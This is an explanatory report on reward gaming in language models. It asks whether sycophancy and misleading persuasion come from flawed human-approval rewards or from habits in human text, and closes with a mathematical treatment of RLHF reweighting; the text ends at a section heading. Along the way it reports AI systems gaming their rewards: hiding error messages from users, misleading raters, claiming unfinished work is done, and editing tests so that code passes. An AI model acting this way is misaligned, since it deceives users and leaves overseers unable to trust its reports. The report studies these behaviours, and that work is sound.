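# What sycophancy and misleading persuasion show about reward gaming in language models

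## Reward gaming before and after training on human text

Reward gaming, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a reward as written but misses what the reward's designers wanted. It is best known from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Most of what people want from a machine is hard to put into a number, so designers choose something they can count and hope it tracks what they want. Chat models also learn partly from a reward, based on people's approval, and they sometimes tell people what they want to hear or argue well for wrong answers. Whether this counts as reward gaming is disputed.

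The standard example of reward gaming comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats round a course. The AI company OpenAI trained an agent on it in 2016. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

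This agent was gaming its reward rather than playing badly, because it did very well by the only measure that shaped its behaviour. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the problem to the specification of the task, not the learning algorithm. They class the targets as a shaping reward, which designers give along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best, and here they made circling better than finishing. A stronger algorithm would not solve the problem, since a weak one might never discover the lagoon and so end up closer to what the designers intended.

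By 2020 Krakovna's team had collected around 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In another, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. This report uses "classical gaming" to mean reward gaming by agents that learned without human text, as in games, robotics and simulated evolution. Such an agent usually begins with random behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, and only slowly settles on sensible behaviour. The lagoon was found through the same kind of trial and error.

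### How developers make a chat model

A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, involves no such reward. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

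A base model's human prior is the set of tendencies it has from predicting human text, before any reward acts on it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many different characters, one of which, the assistant, is drawn out and refined by later training. Anthropic's summary of that work calls human-like behaviour the default, which developers get without trying. That default includes human error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. A model learns about such misconceptions in pretraining, but something else has to select how it answers.

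The usual method of training language models with human feedback goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer by giving each answer a score. In the common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. If one answer scores *d* points above another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). That chance is 50 percent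 when the scores are equal, about 73 percent with a lead of one point, and about 95 percent with a lead of three. Training fits the scores only to the raters' choices, so if raters pick a wrong answer often enough, it gets the higher score.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, normally the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The strength of the penalty helps determine the optimization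 pressure, which is how far training pushes a model towards high reward and away from its starting behaviour.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on raters' choices instead of first training a separate reward model on them. DPO takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those of the starting model, so the formula includes a limit on drift.

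In 2026, developers rarely run the recipe only once. They keep updating the preference data and the reward models, and they can use AI judges instead of people, at the risk of importing the judges' biases (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some teams keep a full RLHF stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes one that uses a publicly available reward model and lowers the reward for overlong answers. For mathematical reasoning and for agents that carry out tasks, developers often skip preference training and reward results that a program can check (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Approval matters most where no such check exists, as in advice or ordinary conversation.

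### The true, human and training rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward" in RLHF. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is far too expensive for every answer in training. The human reward is what raters approve, and raters typically work alone with limited time. The training reward is the cheaper substitute that training optimizes, usually the score from a reward model.

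Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes twice in the same place, so the oak it hit last summer must be a safe spot to wait out a storm. One answer agrees and adds a friendly remark about the tree. Another explains that lightning often returns to the same spot and that a tall tree is a dangerous shelter. The rater has many more comparisons to get through, half remembers the saying, and picks the first answer. This is one gap between the human reward and the true reward, because the agreement gets the higher human reward even though the correction deserves it.

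A reward model learns from this choice and thousands of others. It has access only to features of the text that predict the choice, not to the rater's reasons, and those features may cover more cases than the original lapse. For example, the reward model may generally give higher scores to answers that begin by granting the user's point. If a user then insists that seven times eight is 54, it would give a high score to an answer that agrees, although almost any rater would have marked that answer down. The training reward then differs from the human reward, which is the other gap.

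The two gaps raise different concerns. When a model exploits only the training reward, people who read its output can see that something is wrong and reject it. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute, for example, could see that it was not racing, and Wen and colleagues class its behaviour as unintended but not misleading. A rater exploit wins approval through a weakness in the rater's judgement, without being better behaviour, so it passes the rater's inspection. It should also be harder to learn. The model is trained on the reward model's scores, never on the human reward itself, so an exploit has to carry over from the reward model to real people. Wen and colleagues expect that it can, because the reward model got its weaknesses from people.

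Even the true reward represents only what the developers want. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

### Sycophancy and misleading persuasion

The answer that called the oak safe is a case of sycophancy. The word comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and in Athens it came to mean people who profited from false accusations. In modern English it means insincere flattery for gain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this history assumes a human motive, and that researchers apply the word to models without checking how people perceive the behaviour. An early use in writing on AI did describe a type of character. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), described sycophants in 2021 as people who do whatever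 it takes to make you happy in the short term.

Later definitions mostly leave out the motive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. A slightly wider definition is endorsing a user's stated or implied view when the facts or sound judgement call for correction. This also covers praise for a hopeless business plan, where no single fact is at issue. Sycophancy can be deference, when the model moves towards a view the user has stated, or capitulation, when the model abandons an answer it has already given because the user objects.

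A model should change its answer when the user gives good evidence, and doing so isn't sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change by how well the evidence available at the time supported it, not by whether the new answer is right, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Suggesting lentils to a vegetarian isn't sycophancy either, though Batzner and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the literature doesn't clearly distinguish sycophancy from personalization.

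Misleading persuasion is making a wrong answer more convincing to the person judging it, whether or not the model intends this. Wen and colleagues study it as "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. For example, a user with no opinion of their own might ask which of two readings of a forty-page contract is correct. The model picks the wrong one and supports it with clauses quoted out of context, and the rater has only three minutes to judge the answer.

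Sycophancy exploits a rater's wish to hear certain things, whereas misleading persuasion exploits the rater's inability to check a claim. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the model has no opinion to agree with, but it can still give the same bad contract advice. That advice would lose its advantage if the rater had a week and a lawyer to check it. Flattery might keep some of its advantage, because a person can know better and still enjoy agreement. An answer can be both sycophantic and misleading if it agrees with a mistaken user and invents convincing reasons for the mistake.

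InstructGPT's raters were contractors who judged answers to prompts that mostly came from other people, so the person being flattered was usually not the one giving the rating. In that arrangement, agreeing with the user earns a higher rating only if the rater shares the user's belief or values agreeableness in an answer. When users rate replies to their own messages, the person being flattered also gives the rating.

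### From the boat to the chat model

The link between these behaviours and the boat is an inference. Optimizers exploit flawed rewards, as dozens of classical cases show. Human approval is a flawed reward, and a reward model inherits its flaws and can add others. RLHF optimizes for that reward, so we should expect it to produce exploits of human raters, and sycophancy and misleading persuasion are what those exploits look like in text. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same connection. It begins with the boat and a robot hand that fooled its human observer by hovering in front of a ball, then turns to the language models of 2026, and lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation.

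The first step is the one open to challenge, because it generalizes from agents that learned only from the reward. Rogero says that the early algorithms found their exploits "more or less by accident". The objection is that a model that starts from human text no longer searches blindly. OpenAI made an early version of this point in its post about the boat. It suggested learning from human demonstrations, because nearly all humans would try to finish the course and an agent imitating them would do the same. It also suggested adding human feedback, and a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. Chat models have been trained with very large amounts of both.

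*What Broke & Why* explains the objection by noting that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. This was also true of the boat, but an agent steering at random will eventually enter the lagoon, whereas a pretrained model mostly produces things a person might plausibly write, and the drift penalty penalizes it for straying from them. It may therefore never try an exploit that no person would think of. If so, the boat is weak evidence about chat models, because they don't come across exploits through random exploration as the boat did.

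However, the objection concerns how a model acquires an exploit and leaves open whether training rewards it. If a model sometimes flatters because people do, it doesn't have to discover flattery by blind search before a rater can reward it. But then the flattery comes partly from human text, and it is unclear how much the reward added.

Sycophancy and misleading persuasion are good cases for settling whether reward gaming comes from human text or from reward training, because either could cause them. People flatter each other and argue cleverly for false conclusions, so a model could have learned either habit from text alone, unlike the boat's circling, which no one attributes to copying human racers. Both behaviours also arise in models that developers train on approval, where a flawed reward could select for them. Researchers can therefore compare the same model as a base model, after SFT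 and after RLHF or DPO, and on questions with known answers they can easily measure the true reward at each stage. The SFT stage is harder to interpret because, although it applies no reward of its own, many of the example answers that developers now use come from other chat models, which have usually been through reward training.

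## Two opposed readings of sycophancy and misleading persuasion

Researchers explain sycophancy and misleading persuasion in two ways. On the reward-gaming reading, a model that flatters a user is exploiting its reward just as the boat circling a lagoon does, and human text affects only what the exploit looks like. On the human-prior reading, a model flatters mainly because people do, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the boat. Few researchers hold either view in its pure form, but the pure forms make different predictions, so this section presents the full case for each before turning to the experiments.

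### Rater exploits as ordinary reward gaming

This reading fully accepts the inference from the boat to the chat model. In the argument, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, which for a language model is the model itself.

1. The reward differs from the aim, because raters sometimes approve the worse answer.
2. Optimization moves behaviour to where that difference pays. As Wen and colleagues put it, human approvals "provide less accurate evaluations when they become the optimization target".
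3. Neither of these facts depends on the policy that training starts from.
4. So a model that trains hard enough on approval will learn to exploit its raters, whether it began with random movements or with most of the internet.

Wen and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Krakovna and colleagues reason the same way. They treat a reward learned from human feedback as one more specification that can go wrong, and they discuss a fooled evaluator alongside the boat and the flipped block.

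The case of the fooled evaluator is the best evidence that an agent can learn to exploit its raters without training on human text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents in Atari games and simulated robotics without access to the game's score or any other reward function. People with no special expertise compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from their choices. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour. OpenAI later used the same basic procedure to train InstructGPT.

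One agent was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. It learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to Christiano's team, while others cite a piece that Dario Amodei, a member of that team, published with colleagues the same year. In a flat image, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around one, and blocking the view is easier than grasping. Unlike the boat's circling, this trick passed human inspection, and the agent had no human text to copy it from.

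The hand is a single case, and a second camera would probably have exposed the exploit. It shows that a rater exploit can arise without a human prior, but not that exploits in language models arise the same way.

### A theory of raters who see only part of what happens

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of the problem with the hand. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF assumed that the rater sees everything that happens. Lang and colleagues drop that assumption because assistants now browse the web and run software while the user sees only some of the results.

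Let *G(s)* be the true value of a whole course of events *s*, and let *o(s)* be the part the rater sees. The rater has a belief *B(s′ | o)* about which course of events *s′* lies behind the view *o*, and judges by the average value under that belief:

*G_obs(s)* = Σ *B(s′ | o(s))* · *G(s′)*, summed over every possible *s′*.

*G_obs* is how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with differences in *G_obs* instead of differences in *G*. A standard RLHF algorithm assumes the rater saw everything, so it learns *G_obs* and trains the agent to do what looks good.

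In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. To illustrate why it would, suppose the installation fails and assign the outcomes some invented values. The outcome is worth −4 to the user if the assistant leaves the error message visible, and −5 if it hides the message, because the user then has a broken installation and no clue to what went wrong.

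A user who sees the error judges the outcome at −4. A user who sees a clean log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure (−5) or never touched the system (0). If this user puts the chance of a hidden failure at one in five, the expected value of the clean log is 0.2 × (−5) = −1. That is three points higher than the visible failure, so the user prefers the hidden failure about 95 percent of the time. If the user could see everything, the visible failure would be one point higher, and the user would prefer it about 73 percent of the time.

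Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the agent's work appears better than it is. They measure it by the overestimation error, *E⁺* = max(0, *G_obs* − *G*). Here the error is 4 for the hidden failure and 0 for the visible one. The measure concerns only what the rater believes, so the agent needn't intend to deceive.

In the other failure, overjustification, the assistant gives up too much real value to show the rater its good work. Suppose a different installation succeeds without printing anything, and is worth 6. The user thinks it equally likely that nothing happened, and so judges the result at 3. If the assistant instead prints hundreds of lines of detail, the user has to read through them, which lowers the true value to 5. But the user can now see that the installation worked, and judges it at 5. The underestimation error, *E⁻* = max(0, *G* − *G_obs*),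 drops from 3 to 0.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater isn't truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. By definition, the gap between apparent and true value equals the rater's overestimation minus their underestimation, or *G_obs* − *G* = *E⁺* − *E⁻*. The best-looking behaviour looks at least as good as the truly best one but is worth less, so its average gap is larger. That can happen only if, on average, the rater overestimates it more or underestimates it less.

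The proof holds wherever the agent started, so it covers both a robot hand and a chat model, but it depends on the rater's beliefs. In the example, hiding the error gets better feedback only while the user puts the chance of a hidden failure below 80 percent. A more suspicious user would prefer the visible message. Lang and colleagues add that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct feedback on average, though they call this case unrealistic. They also consider an algorithm that knows and accounts for the rater's beliefs. It can sometimes recover the true values from the same feedback, but in other realistic cases the feedback leaves them ambiguous.

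The theory fits misleading persuasion better than sycophancy. A rater with three minutes for a forty-page contract can read only part of it. Lang and colleagues cite Wen's experiment as evidence of behaviour in line with deceptive inflation. But a user who enjoys agreement may prefer a flattering answer even after seeing all of it. Applying this reading to sycophancy therefore requires the more general point that approval is a flawed measure.

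### Where the reward-gaming argument could fail

Wen and colleagues list their own experiment in the same table as the boat. In that experiment, RLHF raised approval much more than correctness. The table also includes two other language systems. One learned to write barely readable summaries that did well on ROUGE, an automatic score based on overlapping words. The other was trained with a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and wrote longer but worse answers. So learning from human text doesn't by itself protect a model against reward gaming.

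The claim that the starting policy doesn't matter is harder to defend. Lang's theorem describes the behaviour that would be best under *G_obs*, given unlimited comparisons. Real RLHF stops well short of that optimum, and the drift penalty holds the model near its starting point. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, presents a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The bound combines the improvement in the training reward with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Training that raises this bound provably raises the true reward, even though no one can measure it. This result implies that the policy a developer starts from and stays near matters a great deal.

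Some direct evidence also comes from coding. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because they used Qwen 3 models, which tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. With supervised fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS family generalized the habit much more readily. These results suggest that the same opportunities to hack can affect different starting models differently, although they involve coding exploits rather than attempts to win approval.

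The claim about optimization also needs a qualification, because training moves towards an exploit only if the exploit is easier to find than honest success or earns more reward. Hovering was easier than grasping, but a model that knows the capital of France gains little by bluffing about it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that current models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on difficult tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. This pattern fits the qualified claim, but it fits the human-prior reading equally well, because a careless human contractor would cut corners in the same places.

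### Flattery and bluffing as habits of human text

No single author defends the whole of the opposing argument, but most of its steps have defenders.

1. Human text is full of flattery, bluffing and one-sided argument, and pretraining teaches a model to continue such text.
2. These behaviours can therefore appear without any reward for them.
3. Later training mostly selects and adjusts characters that the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues write that their persona selection model "constrains the hypothesis space", and they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition or resentment.
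4. Developers can strengthen or weaken the behaviours by changing the data, without changing any reward.
5. So the behaviours tell us about people and data, and little about what a blind search would find in a flawed reward.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works mainly on reinforcement learning, explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) why the first step applies to language models and not to agents like the boat. He gives the example of an agent watching someone queue for ice cream. The agent learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if it already wants some. In pretraining, however, learning that the next letter is "a" is the same as learning to write "a" in that place, so a language model imitates people without needing a reason to.

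Byrnes thinks today's chat models can seem decent because they inherit human tendencies, but expects powerful agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning to lack those tendencies and be ruthless as a result. Byrnes also sees a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour in language models as developers add more reinforcement learning. On this view, inherited human tendencies explain a lot about present models, but how long that lasts depends on how developers train them.

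Marks and colleagues describe a feature, meaning a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a particular concept, that is strongly active on pretraining text in which people behave sycophantically. When researchers artificially inject this feature while the assistant is answering, the assistant becomes sycophantic. In related work, researchers found an internal direction for sycophancy, and training data, instructions and examples in a prompt can all increase or decrease activity along it. The shared feature suggests that reward training did not create flattery from nothing, because the assistant would then have no particular reason to share it with characters in human text.

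Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find mostly inherited features even if reward training had created many new ones.

Some bluffs also look too pointless for a reward to have selected them. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see how this would win approval. Their example of OpenAI's o3, which sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, is less clear. A person might say that, but the claim also makes an answer look checked, so a rater might reward it.

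### Data, developers and the optimists

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, apply the fourth step to sycophancy. They found that it was largely in place by the end of SFT in three open models, so they give preference training a secondary role. They argue that the usual explanation places responsibility on users' preferences, when the developers who choose the training data may deserve more of it. They note that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement that sycophancy brings, while users are more likely to be harmed. They want developers to select and augment data against sycophancy throughout training, starting with pretraining, because acting only at the preference stage may not be enough.

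This supports only part of the human-prior reading. Developers choose the examples for SFT, and those examples may be more flattering than human text in general. If so, neither the reward nor pretraining is the main cause of the sycophancy.

In "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope say that it will be "easy to instill our values into an AI", a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. They might seem natural supporters of the reading, but Belrose denies that their arguments depend on AI resembling a language model. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes objects that almost the whole essay would have to be thrown out if developers trained future AI differently. Belrose replies in the discussion of that post that the arguments hold in a wide range of cases, as long as developers use "white-box" optimization, which adjusts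 the system's internals directly, and don't rely on outside incentives.

Belrose and Pope are therefore optimistic about the training process, whatever a model's starting point, and shouldn't count as holding the human-prior reading. Unlike an appeal to human text, their position is open to the reward-gaming argument. *Some quick thoughts* argues that RLHF produces systems whose outputs get graders to click approval, which need not be the systems the graders would prefer.

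### Where the human-prior argument could fail

Human text contains plenty of blunt correction as well as flattery. Referees reject papers, and strangers on forums tell each other that they are wrong. Something else must determine which of the two a model favors, and it could be the reward as easily as the SFT data.

Reward training may influence even a base model, because recent pretraining data includes information about earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues say this information appears to influence the characters that current assistants play. A base model that flatters in 2026 may have learned some of its flattery from an earlier assistant shaped by reward training.

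Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour to the pretraining data made the eventual assistant behave better or worse. This shows that data can change behaviour, but not that data caused the behaviour in the first place. Changing the data could correct behaviour that something else caused.

A model's output could look human even if a reward controls its behavior. Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which developers train a model to maximize user engagement. The model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that keeps a particular user talking. Every reply would sound like something a person might write, and none of the characters would need to want engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it.

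Marks and colleagues are also unsure how far persona selection will keep holding. Reinforcement learning from random starting points has produced superhuman players of chess and Go without human demonstrations, so whatever drives those systems can't be a character learned from text. Enough reward training might give a language model something similar. The evidence on whether later training teaches anything new is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, while in another, small models seemed to acquire new abilities from training on difficult chess puzzles. Developers expanded this later training considerably in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that persona selection became a worse guide.

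### Whether "reward hacking" is the right term

Part of the disagreement is about what "reward hacking" means. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, people shared examples of the model lying and cheating in ordinary use, and many called it reward hacking. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes objected that nothing computes a reward when a customer uses the model. Byrnes reserves the term for strategies that earn a high reward during reinforcement learning against the wishes of whoever set it up. If o3 earned reward by cheating during training, that would count, but outsiders didn't know whether it had. Perhaps its training reward was impossible to cheat, but pushed the model to pursue results ruthlessly, which later led it to cheat in ordinary use.

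Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases, and that Anthropic itself had blamed this on reward hacking in training. Byrnes then became more sympathetic to the idea that past reward hacking explained o3's behaviour, but still thought it wrong for a customer to say that the model "reward-hacked" a problem by editing the tests.

Rauno Arike suggested keeping "reward hacking" for reinforcement learning and using "specification gaming" for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, including an objective written in a prompt. Byrnes replied with the example of a customer who asks the model to debug some code without cheating, after which the model deletes the tests. Deleting the tests violates both the letter and the purpose of the request, and Arike agreed that the example fell outside the definition.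 Another commenter, Kei, defended the common, broader usage, in which both terms refer to undesired behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, whether or not the model is being trained. Kei thought it useful to have a word that doesn't depend on the training.

A later post, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. "Task gaming" is cheating on a task stated in the prompt, and an observer can identify it from behaviour alone. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" is undesired behaviour that scores highly on the reward used in training, so identifying it requires knowing the reward. Either can occur without the other. For example, training a model on documents about reward hacking can induce task gaming without any flawed reward. The post classifies sycophancy and deception as misspecified-reward exploitation.

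That classification assumes that a reward reinforced the behaviour, which the human-prior reading denies. If Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy comes from, much of it would fall outside the category. The label could still apply if pretraining and SFT were said to have implicit rewards, but the post rejects this as unhelpfully broad. So a model that misleads a customer isn't exploiting a reward at that moment, and its behaviour in use isn't enough to show whether a reward in training taught it to mislead.

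Byrnes also argues that sycophancy wouldn't be reward hacking even if it came from reinforcement learning on users' reactions, unless the average user dislikes it, and guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it. This fits poorly with Byrnes's own definition, which depends on what the people who set up the reward wanted. A developer who used approval as a proxy for sound advice has not got what it wanted, even if users are pleased. But if the developer wanted engagement, it did get what it wanted, and the complaint should be about that aim rather than a loophole in the reward.

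### What each reading predicts

The two readings differ on five points that experiments can test, though no single result would settle the matter. For instance, sycophancy in a base model would support the human-prior reading, but a reward could still increase it later.

The clearest link to classical gaming would be exploits that no person would think of. According to Byrnes, if developers remove the drift penalty and optimize hard against a reward model, a language model may print "bean" over and over. Any rater would reject that output, so it exploits the reward model and not the rater. A strange exploit that also fooled people would be much stronger evidence for the comparison with the robot hand.

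The human-prior reading may predict that gaming spreads more widely, which would be worse. The agent steering the boat learned a trick for one game, and that would not lead it to cheat at stacking blocks. A model that draws on human characters might generalize gaming further. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people. Their explanation is that a person who does one is more likely to do the other. By the same logic, a model that learns to flatter might also pick up other habits of dishonest people.

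| Point to test | If rater exploits are ordinary reward gaming | If the human prior does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before reward training | Weak or inconsistent, with a clear rise once training rewards it | Already well established in the base model or after SFT, with little change afterwards |
| What preferences favour | Raters and reward models often prefer agreement or a convincing error to a correct answer | Preferences may be neutral or favour the truth, and models flatter anyway |
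| Effect on wrong answers | Reward training makes them more convincing, so approval rises faster than correctness | They stay about as convincing as before, unless the training data changes |
| Exploits unlike anything human | They appear once optimization pressure is high enough | They are rare, and most exploits resemble things people do |
| Spread to other gaming | Limited to tasks whose rewards have similar flaws | Follows traits of character, and can reach tasks where no reward favours it |

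## How a human prior and a flawed reward combine

A third position draws on both readings, holding that the human prior supplies the candidate behaviours, including flattery, and the reward makes each one more or less common depending on how it scores. An early version appears in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which treats the model before reward training as an initial belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

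Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) develop a mathematical theory of sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The theory predicts whether reward training will make a behaviour more common, and by how much, based on how common the behaviour is before training and how the reward scores it.

### The ideal result of reward training

Write *π(y | x)* for the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r(x, y)* for the reward model's score. Let *π₀* be the model before reward training. RLHF then looks for the *π* that maximizes

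average of *r(x, y)* − (1/*β*) · KL(*π* ‖ *π₀*).

The second term is the drift penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if they haven't moved. The number *β* represents the optimization pressure, and a larger *β* weakens the penalty. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) instead uses *β* for the strength of the penalty, so a larger *β* there means less pressure.

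If training could set the probabilities freely, the best choice would be

*π\*(y | x)* = *π₀(y | x)* · e^(*β r(x, y)*) / *Z(x)*,

where *Z(x)* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows with its score, then rescales. Two answers with the same score keep their relative odds. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e^*β*.

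Shapira and colleagues call *π₀* the base policy, but in practice it is usually the SFT model. It therefore reflects both the human prior and whatever the example answers added to it, and the formula can't separate the two.

From this solution, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for how much any behaviour changes. Let *g* measure the behaviour in an answer. Its average changes by

Cov(*g*, e^(*βr*)) / *Z*,

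where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to have larger weights than the rest.

For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreeing with a false belief, the change becomes

*p*(1 − *p*) · (*m₁* − *m₀*) / *Z*.

Here *p* is the base rate (how often the starting model agrees), *m₁* is the average weight of its agreeing answers, and *m₀* is the average weight of its correcting ones. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest when the model agrees half the time and zero when it always agrees or always corrects. Reweighting can change the agreement rate only if the model gives some answers of each kind. If a model always corrects a certain misconception, whatever the user says, reweighting with even a badly flawed reward cannot make it agree.

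### A worked example

Suppose the user who trusts the oak can get only two answers, agreement with a reward of 1 or correction with a reward of 0. At *β* = 2, agreement has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and correction a weight of 1. If the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time, multiplying by these weights gives 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48 for agreement and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for correction. Agreement's share rises to 1.48 / 2.28, or 65 percent.

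The table repeats this calculation for other cases. Its last column covers best-of-*N* selection, which uses a reward model without further training. The model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If agreeing answers always score higher, the user sees an agreeing answer whenever the model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Agreement before | *β* = 2 | *β* = 10 | *β* = 2, with the reward reversed | Best of 16 |
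|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 99.98% | 3% | 97% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under weak pressure, the prior determines how much a flaw in the reward affects the model's behavior. At *β* = 2, the same reward produces a model that agrees most of the time or one that agrees in 7 percent of cases, depending on its prior. The first two rows become almost indistinguishable under the stronger pressure of *β* = 10. The prior then determines little beyond which behaviors are possible, so only the model that started out never agreeing is safe.

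Making agreement rare at the start gives limited protection, because the pressure needed to make it common grows only with the logarithm of the odds against it. Reaching 50 percent agreement requires a *β* of about 1.4 if the model starts at 20 percent, 4.6 if it starts at 1 percent, and 13.8 if it starts at one in a million. Best-of-*N* is far more sensitive to the starting rate. It needs three or four samples to reach 50 percent starting from 20 percent, 69 samples from 1 percent, and nearly 700,000 from one in a million.

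The human-prior reading is therefore right when optimization pressure is low, because two models can then react very differently to the same flawed reward. The reward-gaming reading is right when the pressure is high enough to override a model's starting point, provided that the exploit had some probability to begin with.

The reversed reward shows why the cause of sycophancy can't be reliably inferred from the finished model alone. Every comparison favoured correction, yet the model still agrees with the user 3 percent of the time. A researcher who tested only that model would find some sycophancy and might blame the reward, even though it had removed most of the original sycophancy.

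Real answers vary in quality, so agreeing and correcting answers each have a spread of scores. Under weak pressure, only the difference between the two averages matters. As pressure increases, the highest-scoring answers in each group count for more, and the direction of the change can flip. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. As a numerical illustration, suppose that agreement still scores 1, while one correction in twenty is so well written that it scores 3 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.15. From a base rate of 20 percent, agreement rises to 26 percent at *β* = 1 but falls to 8 percent at *β* = 2, where the few excellent corrections outweigh all other answers. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally charming.

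### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

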